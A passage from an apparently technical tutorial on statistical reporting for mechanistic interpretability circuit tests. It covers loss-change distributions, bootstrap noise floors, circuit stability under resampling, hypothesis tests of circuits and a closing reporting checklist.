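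In the table, only increases in loss count as bad, so its measures would miss the large errors in B if the signs were reversed. The loss would then rise by 0.1 on 90 prompts and fall by 0.9 on ten. The 95th percentile and the mean of the worst tenth would both be 0.1, even though the swaps would have a large effect on ten prompts where they should have none. A report should therefore cover both ends of the distribution of loss changes.

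### What plots and subgroup tables add

A histogram of the changes would show the shape of each distribution. A would have a single narrow peak at zero, B a tall bar at −0.1 and a short one at 0.9, and C two equal bars far apart. A researcher who saw B's histogram would probably read the ten prompts in the short bar.

The histogram leaves out how well the network did before the swaps. A plot of scrubbed loss against original loss, with one point per prompt, shows this. If the swaps are harmless, every point lies on the diagonal. For the XOR network that always returns the first bit, the points lie on a horizontal line at a scrubbed error of 0.5. This suggests that the swaps removed whatever separated the right answers from the wrong ones. For the network that adds 2 too many, the points lie on a vertical line at an original error of 2, because the network did equally badly on all inputs until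 the swaps made its errors differ.

The plot can also show whether a result like C's is plausible. With log loss, which can't fall below zero, half of C's points would have to start at 1 or higher.

Neither plot shows what the failing prompts have in common. To find out, a researcher needs to label the prompts and compare groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts are in the passive voice and all ten of B's failures are among them.

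| Prompts | Number | Mean change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active voice | 80 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Passive voice | 20 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 0.18 |

The last column is necessary because changes can also cancel within a group. If C's increases and decreases were spread evenly over active and passive prompts, both groups would have a mean change of zero. Group sizes also matter, since a mean over 20 prompts is much less certain than a mean over 80.

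### How much the score would move with other prompts

The mean of zero is uncertain if the 100 prompts are a sample of the inputs we care about. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so the more the changes vary, the less certain the mean is. For C, the standard error is 1 / √100 = 0.1, so the true mean change could easily be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2. For A, the range extends at most about 0.004 either side of zero.

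Rai and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the sampling noise in their transfer tests. The bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected.

1. Take the 200 test prompts for one variant and the circuit found for that variant.
2. Draw 200 prompts from this set at random, allowing repeats, and compute the circuit's faithfulness on them.
3. Do the same again with a fresh draw and record the absolute difference between the two scores.
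4. Repeat the previous two steps 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences.

The result is the variant's noise floor. A transfer failed only if it fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two noise floors.

The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but the floors ranged from 1.3 points on an addition variant to 21.9 on an entity-binding variant. Rai and colleagues left out another variant, whose floor was about 122 points because its scores had a denominator close to zero. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a floor of 5.6 points corresponds to a margin of about ±4 points on a single score. A difference of 3 points between two published circuits may therefore mean very little.

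A high floor also makes it easier for a transfer to pass. With a floor of 21.9 points, a circuit could lose 20 points on the new variant and still pass. The procedure could probably be more sensitive, because it compares two circuits on the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Resampling the prompts and recomputing the gap between the two circuits each time would measure the noise in that gap directly.

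### How much the circuit would change

The noise floor is calculated for a fixed circuit. But researchers also find the circuit by averaging over a sample of prompts, and another sample might have produced a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation by repeating the whole search on 100 resampled datasets for each of several tasks and models.

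The circuits averaged 0.56 on the overlap measure that Rai and colleagues used, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The resampled circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average.

This is partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured importance exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty in the mean to about 5% for the exact measurements and at least 10% for those approximate ones. This could still affect which connections a search selects, because the search must set a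 cutoff in its ranking, and many connections near the cutoff may differ by less than this uncertainty.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is strict for small circuits, because two circuits of seven connections that differ in only one have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75. Some of the circuits they found in a Llama model had between 3 and 12 connections. As they acknowledge, the measure also treats all connections as equally important, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing fringe could score badly. Listing how often each connection appears across the resamples would show whether there is such a core.

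### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the single score with a set of yes-or-no tests. The researchers applied three strict ones to six circuits. Two were in small transformers built from known programs, so the correct circuit was known, and the other four were in trained models.

| Test | What it asks | Circuits in trained models that passed |
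|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do the circuit and the full model each score higher on about half of the inputs? | None |
| Independence | If we disable the circuit, is the remaining network's performance unrelated to the full model's? | Induction |
| Minimality | Does every connection in the circuit matter more than most randomly added ones? | Induction, Python documentation |

Both built-in circuits passed all three tests. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three, and so did a circuit for choosing a later year.

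The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input, but it only counts which is higher. A circuit passes if it beats the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. We can apply the same rule to the three hypotheses by comparing the loss before and after the swaps. B fails because the swaps lower the loss on 90% of prompts. C passes with 50%, although it has the largest errors of the three. A would also fail if its swaps lowered the loss by 0.001 on 90 prompts and raised it by 0.009 on ten, even though these changes are negligible. Reports should therefore include a measure of the size of the differences alongside the test result.

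Passing the equivalence test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because the test assumes that the circuit and the model are equivalent and rejects this only if the data clearly contradict it. A poor circuit could therefore pass just because too few prompts were tested. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

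In their more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones, Shi and colleagues measured faithfulness by squaring the difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each input before averaging, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. On this measure, the name-completion and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. So they are clearly not arbitrary collections of parts, even though they failed every strict test. Neither circuit is minimal, but it is more informative to report that the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-completion circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

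### Failures that the sample may not contain

No summary can reveal a failure on inputs that the researcher never tested. If a group makes up 1% of all inputs, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Number of random prompts | Chance of missing a 1% group entirely |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 299 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

One prompt from the group is rarely enough, because it would look like an isolated case. A sample of about 900 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least five from the group.

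If the researcher already suspects a particular group, they can use fewer prompts. They can draw 100 from the group and 100 from everything else, report both results, and give the group a weight of 1% when calculating the overall mean. But this doesn't help with a group that nobody has thought of.

Searching for such groups by slicing the data in many ways makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a hypothesis works equally well everywhere, and a researcher compares 20 subgroups using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. When Shi and colleagues tested many connections for minimality, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 subgroups, each test would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, which brings the overall chance down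 to about 5%. This correction makes real failures in small groups harder to detect. Another option is to search for subgroups in one half of the data and test only the most suspicious ones on the other half.

### Maxima depend on the size of the sample

Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to evaluate circuits in both the average case and the worst case. But the largest error in a random sample is an unreliable guide to the worst case, because it tends to grow with the sample size. Suppose one prompt in a thousand has a change of 10 and all the others stay below 1. A sample of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of including such a prompt, while a sample of 5,000 almost certainly includes one. Using the larger sample would usually raise the reported maximum from below 1 to 10 for the same hypothesis.

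The bootstrap doesn't solve this, because it only redraws prompts already in the sample, so it can't produce a change larger than the largest one observed. The mean of the worst tenth is steadier, but with 100 prompts it still depends on only ten. Summaries of the tail therefore need larger samples than the overall mean.

### The convenience of one number

Researchers often test a long series of hypotheses, as Chan and colleagues did when they refined their account of induction heads. A dozen versions are much easier to compare using one number for each than a histogram for each, and an automated search needs a single number to optimise. One version may also do better than another on one summary and worse on a different one, as with B and D, so researchers have to decide which summary matters more.

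This is a good argument for having a single number, but that number doesn't have to be the mean change. The mean absolute change on single swaps is just as convenient and would have ranked A ahead of B and B ahead of C. If the network's outputs matter more than its loss, the mean output distance could be used instead. A researcher could use one of these to choose between versions and look at the full distribution only for the versions they intend to keep.

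### A short reporting list

A report on an interchange test could include the following alongside its main score.

- The formula for the score, including the similarity measure, how the researcher drew the swaps, and the statistic. Without these, readers may compare two scores that measure different things.
- The mean change and the mean absolute change on single swaps. A large gap between them exposes cancellation.
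- A histogram, or the mean of the worst tenth at each end of the distribution. These expose a few large failures among many small changes.
- A plot of scrubbed loss against original loss. This exposes swaps that damage good predictions and repair bad ones.
- A table of subgroups with their sizes, and the number of subgroups the researcher examined. The table exposes failures concentrated in one kind of input, and the number examined helps readers judge whether a failure might be a false alarm.
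- A margin of error for the score and, for a circuit, how much it changes when the researcher repeats the search on resampled prompts. These expose results that depend on the particular sample.
- The number of distinct prompts, and the smallest group that a sample of that size would probably include. This exposes the rare failures that the test had little chance of finding.
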